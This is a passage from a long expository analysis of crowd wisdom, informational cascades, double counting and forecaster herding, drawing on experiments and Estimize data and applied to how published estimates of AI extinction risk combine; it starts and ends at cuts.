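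The mean became more accurate in 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers and in 54% of the groups that talked. Neither rate differs reliably from 50%. The groups that exchanged numbers still did better when accurate people revised less, as the 2017 explanation implies. But the experiment did not reproduce a dependable tendency for accurate people to revise less. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát suggest that some of their questions may have broken the link between confidence and accuracy, but they do not rule out chance.

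The questions were chosen to vary the share of people whose first answers were on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. Discussion made 69% of the groups more accurate when this share was above half, but only 40% when it was below half. The share made little difference to groups that only exchanged numbers.

Their explanation is that a chat room turns into something like a star network, where anyone may talk but some people talk much more. Groups were significantly more likely to improve when the most talkative member's first answer was in the right direction. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, with a correlation of 0.05. The most talkative member is therefore close to a random draw from the group, and is probably on the right side of the mean if most members are. A more direct test checked whether the share of members on the right side mattered more in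 groups where a few people did most of the talking, but the sample was too small to give a clear answer.

### How the spread of first estimates changes the effect

Golub and Jackson assume that people's first estimates are right on average, in which case uneven influence can only do harm. But first answers to numerical questions usually have a long upper tail, as they did in Zurich. Almaatouq and colleagues worked out what follows from this. In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence, and the group's estimate becomes

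**ω × that person's first estimate + (1 − ω) × the mean of all first estimates**

Here ω measures centralisation, or how much influence is concentrated in one person. It is 0 when everyone has equal influence and 1 when one person has all of it. In the star with five researchers, ω is 0.375.

The example of the five researchers shows why a star can be more accurate than an equal exchange. Equal averaging brings the group to 14%, because one high estimate pulls up the mean. In a star, the group ends up at 9.1%, 9.5%, 10.6%, 12.5% or 28.3%, depending on who is at the hub. If the evidence supports 5%, four of the five possible hubs bring the group closer to it than equal averaging does, and a randomly chosen hub is unlikely to be the person with the high estimate. If the evidence supports 30%, only the researcher at 52% improves on equal averaging as the hub, and the other four make the group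 less accurate.

This comparison measures how often a star network is more accurate than equal averaging, but not how large its errors can be. If the right figure is 5%, the average squared error over the five possible hubs is 133, compared with 81 for equal averaging, because the one bad hub is so far off. Whatever the right figure is, a randomly chosen hub gives a higher average squared error than equal influence, because the group's estimate still equals the mean on average but varies with the choice of hub. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure can change which network performs better.

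To test the theory, they reanalysed four experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. The published paper covers 2,885 people, 54 questions and 687 group estimates. An earlier version, *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, 2020), gave the total as 4,002 people. For each question, they calculated R, a measure of how much better a log-normal curve, which has a long upper tail, fitted the first answers than a normal curve did. R runs from 0, when the normal curve is certainly the better fit, to 1, when the log-normal curve certainly is.

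Groups were significantly more likely to improve after interaction when R was high. When R was above 0.5, groups that interacted had smaller errors than groups that did not, and when it was below 0.5, they had larger errors. On most questions, the first answers had a long upper tail.

Almaatouq and colleagues treated every interaction as a step towards centralisation, even in networks with equal links, because some people always talk more, persuade better or yield less. Their reanalysis is therefore better evidence for comparing influence with no influence than for comparing star networks with even ones. It also covers only positive quantities with known answers. One practical advantage of R is that anyone who has the first estimates can calculate it without knowing the true answer.

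Centola (2022) concludes in a review, *The network science of collective intelligence*, that reducing centralisation is the most reliable way for a network to improve a crowd's judgment. Almaatouq and colleagues find no support for preferring networks with evenly spread influence in every context. Both can be right. A designer who knows that first answers will have a long tail and that the crowd tends to overestimate may do better with some centralisation. A designer who knows neither, and who cares about large errors, has good reason to keep influence even.

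### What this means for skewed estimates of AI risk

Answers to surveys of AI risk are very probably lopsided in the same way. A probability cannot be below zero, so when the median is low, a few answers may be far above it but none can be far below. The LEAP panel's median for slow progress was 2%, so no answer could be more than two points below it, but a single answer of 99% among a hundred people would raise the mean by about a point.

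Influence can therefore raise the median without any new evidence, but how much it rises depends on the scale people use to average their estimates. If each of the five researchers puts half the weight on their own estimate and an eighth on each of the others, one round of averaging probabilities raises the median from 5% to 10.6%. Averaging log-odds instead raises it only to 5.7%. We can't tell from the candy-jar experiments which scale people use when they adjust a small probability.

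In those experiments, a rising median was usually an improvement, because people tend to guess too low when they count things. Becker, Brackbill and Centola compared the median, the mean and the truth in the even networks before anyone saw another answer. In 21 of 24 cases where people estimated a count, moving the median toward the mean would bring it closer to the truth, at least at first. With percentages, where people had no consistent tendency to guess low, this held in only 18 of 35 cases.

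There is no similar regularity from which to judge whether the median p(doom) is too low. For the five researchers, 14% is closer to the truth than 5% only if the right figure is above 9.5%, and they disagree about whether it is. People who think most experts are complacent will see the rise as learning, while those who think a few alarmists dominate the debate will see it as contamination, and neither group can cite a result that would persuade the other.

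### Recent work on who should yield

If the benefit of sharing depends on the right people changing their minds, it may help to make everyone better at judging when to do so. Mahjabin and Baten simulated this with data from 1,837 people who had answered 60 questions in earlier experiments. Their simulated people gave more weight to contacts who had better evidence or belonged to their own political party. Networks of more intellectually humble people, modelled as responding more to the quality of evidence and less to party, ended up with smaller errors and less polarisation. Diversity fell, but by less than individual error did, so the collective answer improved.

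The result follows fairly directly from the simulation's design. Participants in the earlier experiments had not given reasons for their answers, so Mahjabin and Baten invented a score for each person's evidence and made it rise with the person's accuracy. Anyone who followed the better evidence was therefore following the more accurate people. In a debate where a persuasive argument may be wrong, humility could just as well make people less accurate.

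In *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that first estimates are right on average and calculate who should yield to others' estimates. If everyone errs in the same direction, the least biased people should have all the influence. If some people are too high and others too low, their biases can cancel. For example, if one person is 10 points too high and another is 5 points too low, giving the first a weight of one third and the second a weight of two thirds produces an unbiased answer. Tian and colleagues proved that the right degrees of stubbornness can produce any such set of weights, as long as everyone in the network can influence everyone else at least indirectly. Even a star network, where everyone is connected through one central person, would do well with a badly mistaken person at the center if that person yielded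 enough.

All this requires knowing each person's bias. Tian and colleagues suggest measuring it on questions from the same field that already have answers, or letting people learn it from each other's track records. For extinction, those questions would have to be about AI progress or smaller accidents, and they would help only if people err in the same direction on them as they do on extinction.

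Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error*, had groups of language models answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, first alone and then over several rounds of discussion. They varied how much status each model had in the group and whether the high-status models were also the competent ones. Mixing different models without status differences improved accuracy only modestly and inconsistently. Accuracy rose much more when the competent models had more influence. When the less competent models had more influence, repeated discussion made the groups worse and could eliminate useful disagreement.

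Das and Roy also gave models identical evidence from sources of different status. The models gave more weight to the high-status source, especially when its evidence was weak or wrong. Much of the lost accuracy returned when a rule limited how far a model could shift its answer if the evidence conflicted with the source's influence. The experiments tested language models, not people, on questions with definite answers. But they could separate the effect of an argument from that of the speaker's standing, which is hard to do when the speaker is a famous scientist.

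### How the public debate on AI risk compares

In every group that improved in these experiments, people first made their estimates alone. People who state a p(doom) have usually already seen several others, so averaging their figures combines less independent information.

The even networks improved because people who were nearer the truth revised their estimates less. In public, people also resist revising an estimate because they have put their name to it, built an organisation around it or argued for it for years, and these motives may have nothing to do with accuracy. Field describes estimates ranging from near zero to 99%. In DeGroot's model, if one person at each end of that range refused to move while everyone else kept averaging, everyone else would end up somewhere between the two, at a point that did not depend on their own first estimates. Participants who estimated the number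 of candies in a jar could perhaps tell when they had a good method for counting them, but nobody has had the practice at predicting extinction that would teach them when to trust their own judgment.

Influence in the debate is also very uneven, because news articles keep quoting estimates from the same few scientists and executives. The network is much closer to a star than to one in which everyone has four contacts. A star can still help if its hubs are well chosen, and a pioneer of neural networks surely knows more about AI than a random hub in an online experiment knew about calories. It is less clear that such knowledge improves estimates of extinction risk, since experts with comparable knowledge give figures that are tens of percentage points apart. People with startling estimates may also get more attention. If so, hubs are overrepresented in the long upper tail, and the argument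 that a random hub will usually moderate the mean no longer applies.

People who publish a p(doom) often also publish their reasons, which most of these experiments left out. Readers can check an argument in a way they can't check a bare number. Becker cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked made more accurate estimates than large crowds of independent people, and participants reported that giving arguments was an important part of the discussion. Sharing reasons could likewise improve estimates of AI risk, and experts and forecasters have taken part in organised debates meant to establish whether it does. A headline that gives only a name and a percentage omits the reasons, which are the part most likely to make readers' own estimates more accurate.

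## Informational cascades and double counting

People who take a public position on AI risk mostly do so one after another, and the later ones know what positions the earlier ones took. Two papers written independently showed that a long line of sensible people can then settle on the wrong answer, even though their combined evidence is more than enough to find the right one. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) described this as herding. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term still used, "informational cascade". In a cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, so later choices add no information.

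### How a cascade starts

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to sign a statement about a safety problem. Signing is right if the problem is real, and there is initially an even chance that it is. Each researcher investigates privately and reaches a finding that is correct two times in three, independently of everyone else's. They can see who signed and who declined before them, but not what those people found. They only want to make the right choice.

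The first researcher acts on their own finding, so everyone who chooses later can work out what it was. If the second researcher's finding agrees with the first, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two findings cancel out and the second researcher is undecided. Assuming undecided researchers follow their own finding, the second choice also reveals what the second researcher found.

If the first two researchers both sign, the odds that the problem is real are 4 to 1, because each positive finding doubles them. A negative finding would lower the third researcher's odds to 2 to 1, which is still high enough to sign. Because the third researcher signs whatever the finding, that signature adds no information. The fourth researcher and every later one therefore start from the same 4 to 1 odds and also sign whatever they find.

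If the first two disagree, the third starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one side leads by two. Starting from a tie, the next two researchers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, and otherwise the count returns to a tie. One cascade in five is wrong. If each finding is correct with probability p, then

**chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)**

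This gives a 31% chance of a wrong cascade when p is 0.6 and a 10% chance when p is 0.75. Cascades also start early. When p is two thirds, the chance that ten researchers choose without starting one is below 2%.

In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, undecided people toss a coin instead. The second person to sign may then have a negative finding, so a cascade can start on weaker evidence. This raises the chance that the cascade is wrong from 20% to 29%.

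Each researcher in the cascade still gains by joining it, since the crowd is right 80% of the time and a lone finding only 67%. But a hundred unanimous signatures from a cascade provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, so the group as a whole is less accurate. If 101 researchers had all followed their own findings, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

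Banerjee calls this loss the herd externality and illustrates it with two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A arrives first. The second diner's information cancels the first's, which leaves the slight initial preference for A, so everybody eats at A. If the second diner had acted on their own information and gone to B, the third would have learned that this information favoured B and gone there too, as would the rest.

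A group can therefore do better when its members see fewer of each other's choices. Banerjee showed that everyone might agree in advance to stop the first few people from observing each other. In the example of the statement, hiding the first ten choices until all ten researchers have chosen cuts the chance of a wrong cascade from 20% to about 10%. Hiding the first fifty cuts it to below 1%, but those fifty researchers do worse as a result, because they are right only two times in three.

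### Prominent first movers and small surprises

A slightly better-informed first mover can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first researcher's finding is correct 70% of the time and everyone else's 67%. A second researcher whose finding disagrees has weaker evidence and so defers to the first, as does everyone after. The group is then wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% if the first researcher were no better informed than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that a single leader who decides everything is often unrealistic, and expect that in richer settings the first mover would have disproportionate influence rather than total control.

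An expert who comes late can break a cascade. Someone whose findings are correct more than 80% of the time can rationally go against it, because their own evidence outweighs the two findings behind the cascade. Their choice then gives everyone after them new information. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed people should ideally go last, but find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

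Cascades are also fragile. Followers add no evidence to the two findings that started the cascade, so one public report as reliable as a single researcher's finding is enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each finding is correct 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public reports, 86% with an average of one report per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten. Conformity based on social pressure or the benefits of agreeing, by contrast, becomes harder to break as more people join.

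### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory test of informational cascades in 1997. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another urn held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn, and each participant privately saw one ball from it. Participants then announced in turn which urn they thought the balls came from, and earned money if they were right. When the early announcements made it rational for later participants to ignore their own ball, cascades usually formed.

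Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that laboratory cascades came from rational updating. In their own experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than rational updating did. The two are easy to confuse because a participant whose signal agrees with the crowd makes the same announcement either way. Only the choices of participants whose signal contradicts the crowd show which one they are following.

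In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments to study those people. Rational participants would have gone against their own ball whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. In a 2008 version of the paper, Weizsäcker reported that people who should have followed others earned 53% of what they could have.

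This estimate probably understates how well people did. The experimenters had told participants how reliable the balls were, but Weizsäcker estimated the reliability from the draws that occurred. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) used the true values and analysed 30,683 decisions, most of them from the same experiments. In this analysis, people who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's, and earned 87% of what they could have. People whose own evidence was the better guide relied on it 92% of the time. Both analyses find a bias towards one's own evidence, but it is much smaller in the second.

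The third researcher in the example, who has a negative finding and sees two signatures, faces odds of 2 to 1 in favor of signing. Many people would trust their own finding and decline. Declining makes them more likely to be wrong, but it reveals their finding to later researchers, so real cascades should start later than the theory predicts and rest on more evidence.

Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, asked people questions with two possible answers, about topics such as the areas of shapes, the painter of a picture or the date of a historical event. Some participants saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others did not. The laboratory experiment used 25 questions that most people answered correctly on their own. Over eight sessions, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases among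 people who saw no earlier votes, and in 160 among people who did. But individual votes became more accurate when people saw earlier votes. The cascade model predicts this combination, because each person gains from following a crowd that is usually right, while the crowd loses the protection of many independent judgments.

When 100 people answered in turn online, the groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a wrong majority showed no tendency to correct itself. Frey and van de Rijt explain this with a model in which weak social influence allows only one stable outcome, a correct majority. Strong influence adds a second stable outcome, in which most people are wrong and each newcomer sees good reason to agree with them.

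Influence can even help when most people would be wrong on their own. The majority of a large independent crowd is then almost certain to be wrong, but when people vote in turn, a few early voters who happen to be right sometimes lead the majority to the right answer. In the groups of 100, the majority was right on 9% of such questions without influence and on 30% with it. The smaller online groups showed no gain, and the experiments included few questions of this kind, so the effect is uncertain. Still, anyone who thinks most experts are badly wrong about AI risk, in either direction, has less reason to want the experts' judgments kept independent.

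### Why exact numbers should prevent cascades

A signature looks the same whether the signer is 51% or 99% sure, and cascades depend on this loss of detail. If the researchers instead published the exact probability that the problem is real, the second researcher would report 80% after two positive findings. The third would report 89% after a positive finding and 67% after a negative one. Readers could therefore infer the third finding and use it as evidence, and they could do the same with every later finding.

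In Ho Lee (1993) proved that rational people converge to the truth if their choices are detailed enough to show exactly what they believe. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) restates the result, and Banerjee explains a similar case the same way, saying that there is no herd externality if choices always reveal everything their makers know. In principle, a sequence of published p(doom) figures should therefore be safe from cascades, even if everyone has read all the earlier ones.

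Rounding weakens this protection. If the researchers round to the nearest ten percentage points, the exchange works until one side leads by six findings. The next person's probability is then either 97% or 99%. Both round to 100%, so a cascade begins. The cascade is wrong 1.5% of the time, compared with 20% for signatures. Eyster and Rabin prove in general that, when people choose from evenly spaced answers, the highest possible chance of a herd at the wrong extreme is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers available.

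Rounding does more harm when each new piece of evidence is weak. Suppose everything known so far points to a p(doom) of 10%, and a researcher has private evidence that would justify either 8% or 12%. If people only say 5%, 10% or 20%, this researcher says 10% in both cases. The next researcher learns nothing from that report and, with similarly weak evidence, also says 10%. The figure can stay at 10% after a hundred such reports, even if nearly all the private evidence points the same way and, taken together, would justify a very different number. Many of the best-known figures are round, such as Hinton's 10% to 20% and Amodei's 25%.

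Threshold figures are even coarser. The statement that 48% of survey respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome groups those who answered 10% with those who answered 90%. The respondents may have given precise answers, but a reader who sees only the headline cannot recover them.

People who herd rationally, combining their evidence correctly, can often be wrong, as in the 20% of cases where the signatories err, but they can rarely be both wrong and very confident. Eyster and Rabin show that if two possibilities start out equally likely, rational people will be 99% sure of the false one at most about 1% of the time, whatever the arrangement. If a community often became nearly certain of something false, a rational cascade could not explain it.

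### Treating every report as fresh evidence

Eyster and Rabin explain such confident mistakes with a single change to the model. Their people take each earlier report at face value, as if its author had seen nobody else's. They draw the correct inference from each report on its own, but neglect that the second person had already listened to the first, so they double count the first person's information.

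It is easiest to follow in log-odds, where independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Let s₁ be the first person's private evidence, s₂ the second's, and so on. A rational person's report is the sum of all the evidence so far, each piece counted once. A naïve person adds up all the earlier reports and then adds their own evidence:

**report of person t = sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + 2sₜ₋₂ + 4sₜ₋₃ + … + 2ᵗ⁻²s₁**

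The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, once from the first report and once from the second. The fourth person counts it four times, once from each of the first two reports and twice from the third. By the tenth report, the first person's evidence has a weight of 256, half the total of 512, while the tenth person's own evidence has a weight of 1.

Suppose the chances are even at first, and each private finding doubles the odds one way or the other. The first two people find evidence that the problem is real and the next four find evidence against it:

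| Person | Own evidence | Rational report | Naïve report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | For | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | Against | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | Against | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | Against | 33% | 99.6% |
| 6 | Against | 20% | 99.998% |

All six naïve people report exact probabilities, which is the protection Lee identified, but it fails because none of them corrects for evidence that is counted more than once. The sixth is almost certain that the problem is real, although four of the six findings point the other way.

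Eyster and Rabin simulated longer sequences in which the strength of the private evidence varied from useless to nearly conclusive. By the tenth report, 11% of naïve people were at least 95% sure of the wrong answer, compared with 0.2% of rational ones. They also proved that naïve reports always reach complete certainty, whether right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in that proof and closed it without changing the conclusion, in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*.

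Naïve people can even do worse by listening to others. Suppose the penalty for an answer is the fourth power of its error, so large errors receive far larger penalties than small ones. Someone who always answers 50% receives a penalty of 1/16. A naïve person late in the sequence receives an average penalty of 1/9, because about one in nine sequences ends in certainty about the wrong answer. Extra information never makes rational people do worse on average.

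Avoiding double counting takes a lot of work. A late speaker has to judge how much the first speaker influenced the second, how much those two together influenced the third, and so on (Richardson et al., 2025). According to Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022), rational people should imitate a crowd only a little, because earlier imitation makes most of what they see redundant, but it is unrealistic to expect people to fully discount the redundant information.

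Enke and Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from the signals of four computers. Some saw all four signals. Others saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each the average of that signal and one of the other three. Both groups had the same information, because the instructions explained how the reports were calculated and participants could work out the other signals from the first signal and the reports. For example, if the signals are 40, 10, 20 and 10, their average is 20. The second group sees 40, 25, 30 and 25, and someone who averages these gets 30, because the first signal has a weight of five eighths instead of a quarter.

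Many participants made this mistake to a large extent, while others corrected for it almost completely. Most could do the necessary arithmetic. Pointing out the overlap between the reports improved their answers a great deal, so the main difficulty seems to be noticing the problem. People who read p(doom) figures have a harder task, since nobody tells them who influenced whom.

Eyster and Rabin argue that people can give others too little weight overall, as they did in the urn experiments, and still count the first speaker several times over. How much weight someone gives to others as a whole is separate from how they divide it between early and late speakers. Eyster and Rabin think experimenters have paid too much attention to underweighting, since double counting does more to determine whether a long sequence of people reaches the truth.

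People who state a p(doom) may also average the figures they have heard with their own, instead of adding up the evidence behind them. The reports then no longer become extreme, but the first speaker's estimate keeps half the weight. Suppose the first researcher says 40%, and every later researcher's own impression is 4%. The second averages 40% and 4% and says 22%. The third averages 40%, 22% and 4% and also says 22%, as does everyone after that. A survey of a hundred such researchers would find a median of 22% and near-total agreement, although 99 of them would have said 4% if they had not heard anyone else's estimate.

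### Which public acts about AI risk fit which model

Signing an open statement comes closest to the cascade model, because it is a yes-or-no act and the names are public. The model best fits people who sign after publication, when they can see who has already signed. It fits the first signatories less well if the organisers approached them separately without telling them about each other. In the model, everyone also knows who declined, but readers of a list of signatures can't tell a researcher who refused from one who wasn't asked, so support can look more one-sided than it was.

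Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for examples in which people have no reason to agree except what they learn from each other. Statements about AI risk don't meet this condition, because a statement has more political effect with more names on it, which gives even people with doubts a reason to sign. Researchers may also sign or decline to protect their reputation. A long list of names can therefore come about even if nobody ignores their own evidence. Whether or not they do, a reader who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is should give little extra weight to the later names.

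Resigning over safety is also a yes-or-no act, but it means giving up a job. Someone who does that while most colleagues stay probably has strong evidence or strong convictions, so outsiders learn more from the first resignation than from a signature. They may learn less from later resignations if the people leaving have seen the first and have no evidence of their own.

Double counting is a more plausible danger than informational cascades for published numbers. Compilations such as PauseAI's list present dozens of figures without showing who had read whose estimates, so readers may count each one as a separate judgment. News articles that repeat the same few estimates create the same problem. The risk is lower when a figure comes with its reasons, because readers may notice that they have seen the same argument before.

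The pure form of naïve herding predicts that everyone ends up nearly certain and on the same side, which does not describe the debate as a whole. The LEAP medians were 2% and 10%, and individual figures still differ widely. Naïve averaging would fit moderate medians better, but so would people ignoring each other, so the medians alone are no evidence that anyone double counted. The extreme pattern is more likely in small circles whose members mostly hear each other.

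New evidence could help distinguish cascades from naïve herding. If a group's agreement on a high or low p(doom) is a cascade, it rests on very little evidence, so one credible public result should be enough to make many members change their position. Naïve herders would hardly change their estimates, because they would count the same result as just one more report against a large sum of earlier ones.

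## Herding among forecasters who publish their numbers

In the cascade model, people copy earlier choices only because those choices hold information. Clients and employers judge professional forecasters by what they publish, which gives forecasters another reason to watch each other's numbers. Economists have studied the effects in forecasts of company earnings, inflation and exchange rates. The actual figures come out within months or a few years, so researchers can check whether forecasts lean too far toward or away from the crowd.

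### Copying to protect a reputation

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Society loses that information, but copying may be rational for managers who care about their reputations in the labour market.

The argument depends on how observers recognise ability. Suppose able forecasters all read the evidence the same way and are right three times in four, while the rest are only guessing. Observers can't tell them apart, so they start by giving everyone a 50% chance of being able. Two forecasters then answer a yes-or-no question, one after the other. If observers take both answers at face value and later learn the outcome, Bayes' rule gives these chances that the second forecaster is able:

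| The second forecaster was | Chance of being able |
|---|---|
| Right, like the first | 64% |
| Right, unlike the first | 50% |
| Wrong, like the first | 50% |
| Wrong, unlike the first | 17% |

Forecasters don't lose reputation for a mistake they share with others, because able people make the same mistakes, and they don't gain any by being right alone, because two able people would have agreed. Even a second forecaster who is 90% sure that the first is wrong does better by copying. On average, observers would then put the chance that the second forecaster is able at 51%, compared with 47% after disagreement. Observers who suspected the copying would give less credit for agreement.

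Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required able people's information to be more closely correlated than other people's. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this correlation is unnecessary, except in degenerate cases. A forecaster who simply wants to be seen to be right has a reason to publish the more likely outcome. After a credible first forecast, that may be the first forecaster's answer, even if the second forecaster's own evidence points to a different one.

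Forecasters who copy others to learn from them will copy less if those others seem badly informed, but those who do it to protect their reputations will keep copying as long as their audience respects the people they copy.

### Why some forecasters gain by standing apart

Other rewards push forecasters away from the crowd. Suppose "yes" has a 60% chance of being right, and ten forecasters compete for a prize split equally among those who are right. If nine of them say "yes", the tenth can expect 6% of the prize by joining them and 40% by saying "no". The tenth should therefore say "no" even though they believe "yes" is more likely.

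Economists use the term anti-herding for publishing a number further from other people's than one's honest estimate. Allayioti and Garratt (2026), in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, explain that currency strategists might do this because a strategist who is right when others are wrong gains more visibility and clients than one who is right along with everybody else. Lobo found anti-herding in forecasts of a US manufacturing index and linked it to rewards for having the best forecast in a given month.

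### What happened when Estimize hid the crowd's forecasts

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied how seeing other forecasts affects a crowd on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. A third of the users they studied were financial professionals and a fifth were students. Each company had a page showing everyone's forecasts and their average, and the site logged who had opened that page before forecasting. The data covered 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015.

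For the same announcement, estimates from users who had looked at the page were about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings than estimates from users who had not. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's estimates, the average from users who had not looked was closer in 59% of cases. The identity between error and diversity explains both results, because looking reduced diversity by more than it reduced individual errors.

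Da and Huang also estimated how much weight users gave to their own information. They treated each forecast as a mixture in which a user's private information has weight k and the current consensus has the rest. If h is the weight that would make this user's forecast as accurate as possible, then

**slope = 1 − h/k**

where the slope measures how strongly a forecast's error depends on its distance from the consensus. Someone who gives their own information too much weight will tend to be too high when they are above the consensus and too low when they are below it, which makes the slope positive. It was 0.42 for users who had not looked and 0.15 for those who had. They therefore gave their own information about 1.7 times and 1.2 times the ideal weight.

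Even users who had looked at others' forecasts relied on their own information more than was good for their accuracy. Da and Huang point out that this overconfidence can make the crowd's forecast more accurate, because it adds private information that a more sensible forecaster would have held back.

These comparisons are weakened by the possibility that people look at the page precisely when they know little themselves. In 2015, Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly selected stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly selected users, who could still see the average Wall Street forecast. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one closest in time from a user who could see both, and kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs.

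The users who could see everything made slightly more accurate forecasts, by about 0.2 cents, and gave less weight to their own information. Their forecasts were 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. If neither method were better, blind forecasts would do at least this well about one time in forty, so their advantage is probably real.

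In a pilot covering 13 of these stocks, users could revise their blind forecasts as soon as the page reappeared. The blind forecast was then close to a user's own impression, apart from the influence of the Wall Street figure, and the revised one was an overall view. The blind average was more accurate for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny, however, and the total error of the blind forecasts was no smaller, because the ten gains added up to 3.2 cents and so did the two losses. Nearly all of the loss was on the drug company Gilead.

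The results convinced Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from all users until they had made their own, starting in November 2015. Its average forecast had beaten Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments, and beat it 64% of the time for the same stocks in the following year. The improvement was about nine percentage points for announcements with up to ten forecasts, and about four for those with more than thirty. Estimize kept no group of stocks on the old system for comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

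Da and Huang also scored users' influence from who viewed whose forecasts, using Google's method for ranking websites. Influential users were no more accurate than others, but people gave even less weight to their own information when the page included forecasts from influential users. When influential users forecast above the consensus on a day when the company's shares did badly, the final consensus tended to become less accurate. The falling price suggested that these forecasts were too optimistic, but later users did not fully correct them.

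### Telling herding from shared information

Without an experiment, researchers usually see only the published forecasts, which may be similar just because forecasters share information, as Michael Clements notes in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*. Researchers can address this problem by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Allayioti and Garratt describe a widely used test that does this, which Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati introduced in 2006.

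The test assumes that an honest forecaster publishes a number that is as likely to be too high as too low, given what they know. This should hold whether the number is above or below the consensus. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst privately expects $1.10. If the analyst publishes $1.04 to stay close to the others, the forecast will be too high less than half the time. If the analyst publishes $1.20 to stand out, it will be too high more than half the time.

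Researchers therefore calculate the share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high and the share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low, then average the two. An average of 0.5 fits honest forecasts, a lower one indicates herding, and a higher one anti-herding.

Shared information does not distort this result. Analysts who have read the same report may publish nearly identical forecasts, but each is still as likely to be too high as too low. The test also allows for surprises that affect everyone. If a sudden recession makes 70% of the forecasts on each side of the consensus too high, the two shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and their average is still 0.5.

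Herding has a narrower meaning in this test than in the rest of the discussion. Someone who learns from the consensus and honestly reports the resulting view scores 0.5, so that score does not show that forecasts are independent. The Estimize users who had looked at others' forecasts would count as mild anti-herders, because they still gave their own information slightly too much weight, but their average was less accurate.

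Several studies that used this test found forecasts too far from the consensus. In *Do German security analysts herd?*, about 60% of earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005 were above both the consensus and the actual earnings, or below both. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found anti-herding in forecasts of housing starts. Allayioti and Garratt tested forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, made between the mid-1990s and 2024, and found that 77% of forecasters scored above 0.5. If all the forecasters had been honest, about half would have scored above 0.5 by chance.

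A different test uses forecasters' revisions. Forecasters appear to be herding if those above the consensus tend to lower their next forecast and those below it tend to raise theirs. On the same currency data, this test indicated herding in almost nine out of ten cases when Allayioti and Garratt assumed that forecasters knew the current consensus, but in less than half when they assumed that forecasters knew only an earlier one.

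*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that common tests can indicate herding even when forecasters ignore one another. In Clements's model, this happens when forecasts differ because of noise, meaning anything in a forecast that does not make it more accurate. Suppose the consensus for inflation is 2% and a passing hunch leads one economist to forecast 3%. A month later the hunch has faded and the economist forecasts 2%. The revision looks like herding, although the economist never looked at the consensus. Clements applied the tests to US survey forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 and concluded that the results did not support herding.

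Noise can also look like anti-herding. The economist's 3% is above both the consensus and what the evidence supports, so it will probably turn out too high. Honest overconfidence has the same effect, so a score above 0.5 does not prove that anyone exaggerated on purpose. Allayioti and Garratt attribute much of the disagreement in their data to noise and genuine differences of opinion. The evidence that forecasters do not generally stay too close to the consensus is stronger than the evidence that they deliberately avoid it.

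*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* reaches the opposite conclusion about incentives. It uses mergers between brokerage firms, which can change how many analysts follow a company. In its model, adding analysts narrows the spread of forecasts if analysts want to be close to each other and widens it if they want to stand apart. The mergers provided strong evidence of an incentive to herd. This finding may be compatible with the other results, because analysts who want to stay close to the crowd may also overrate their own information, and the second tendency may be stronger.

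### The 1.5 to 4.5 degree range for climate sensitivity

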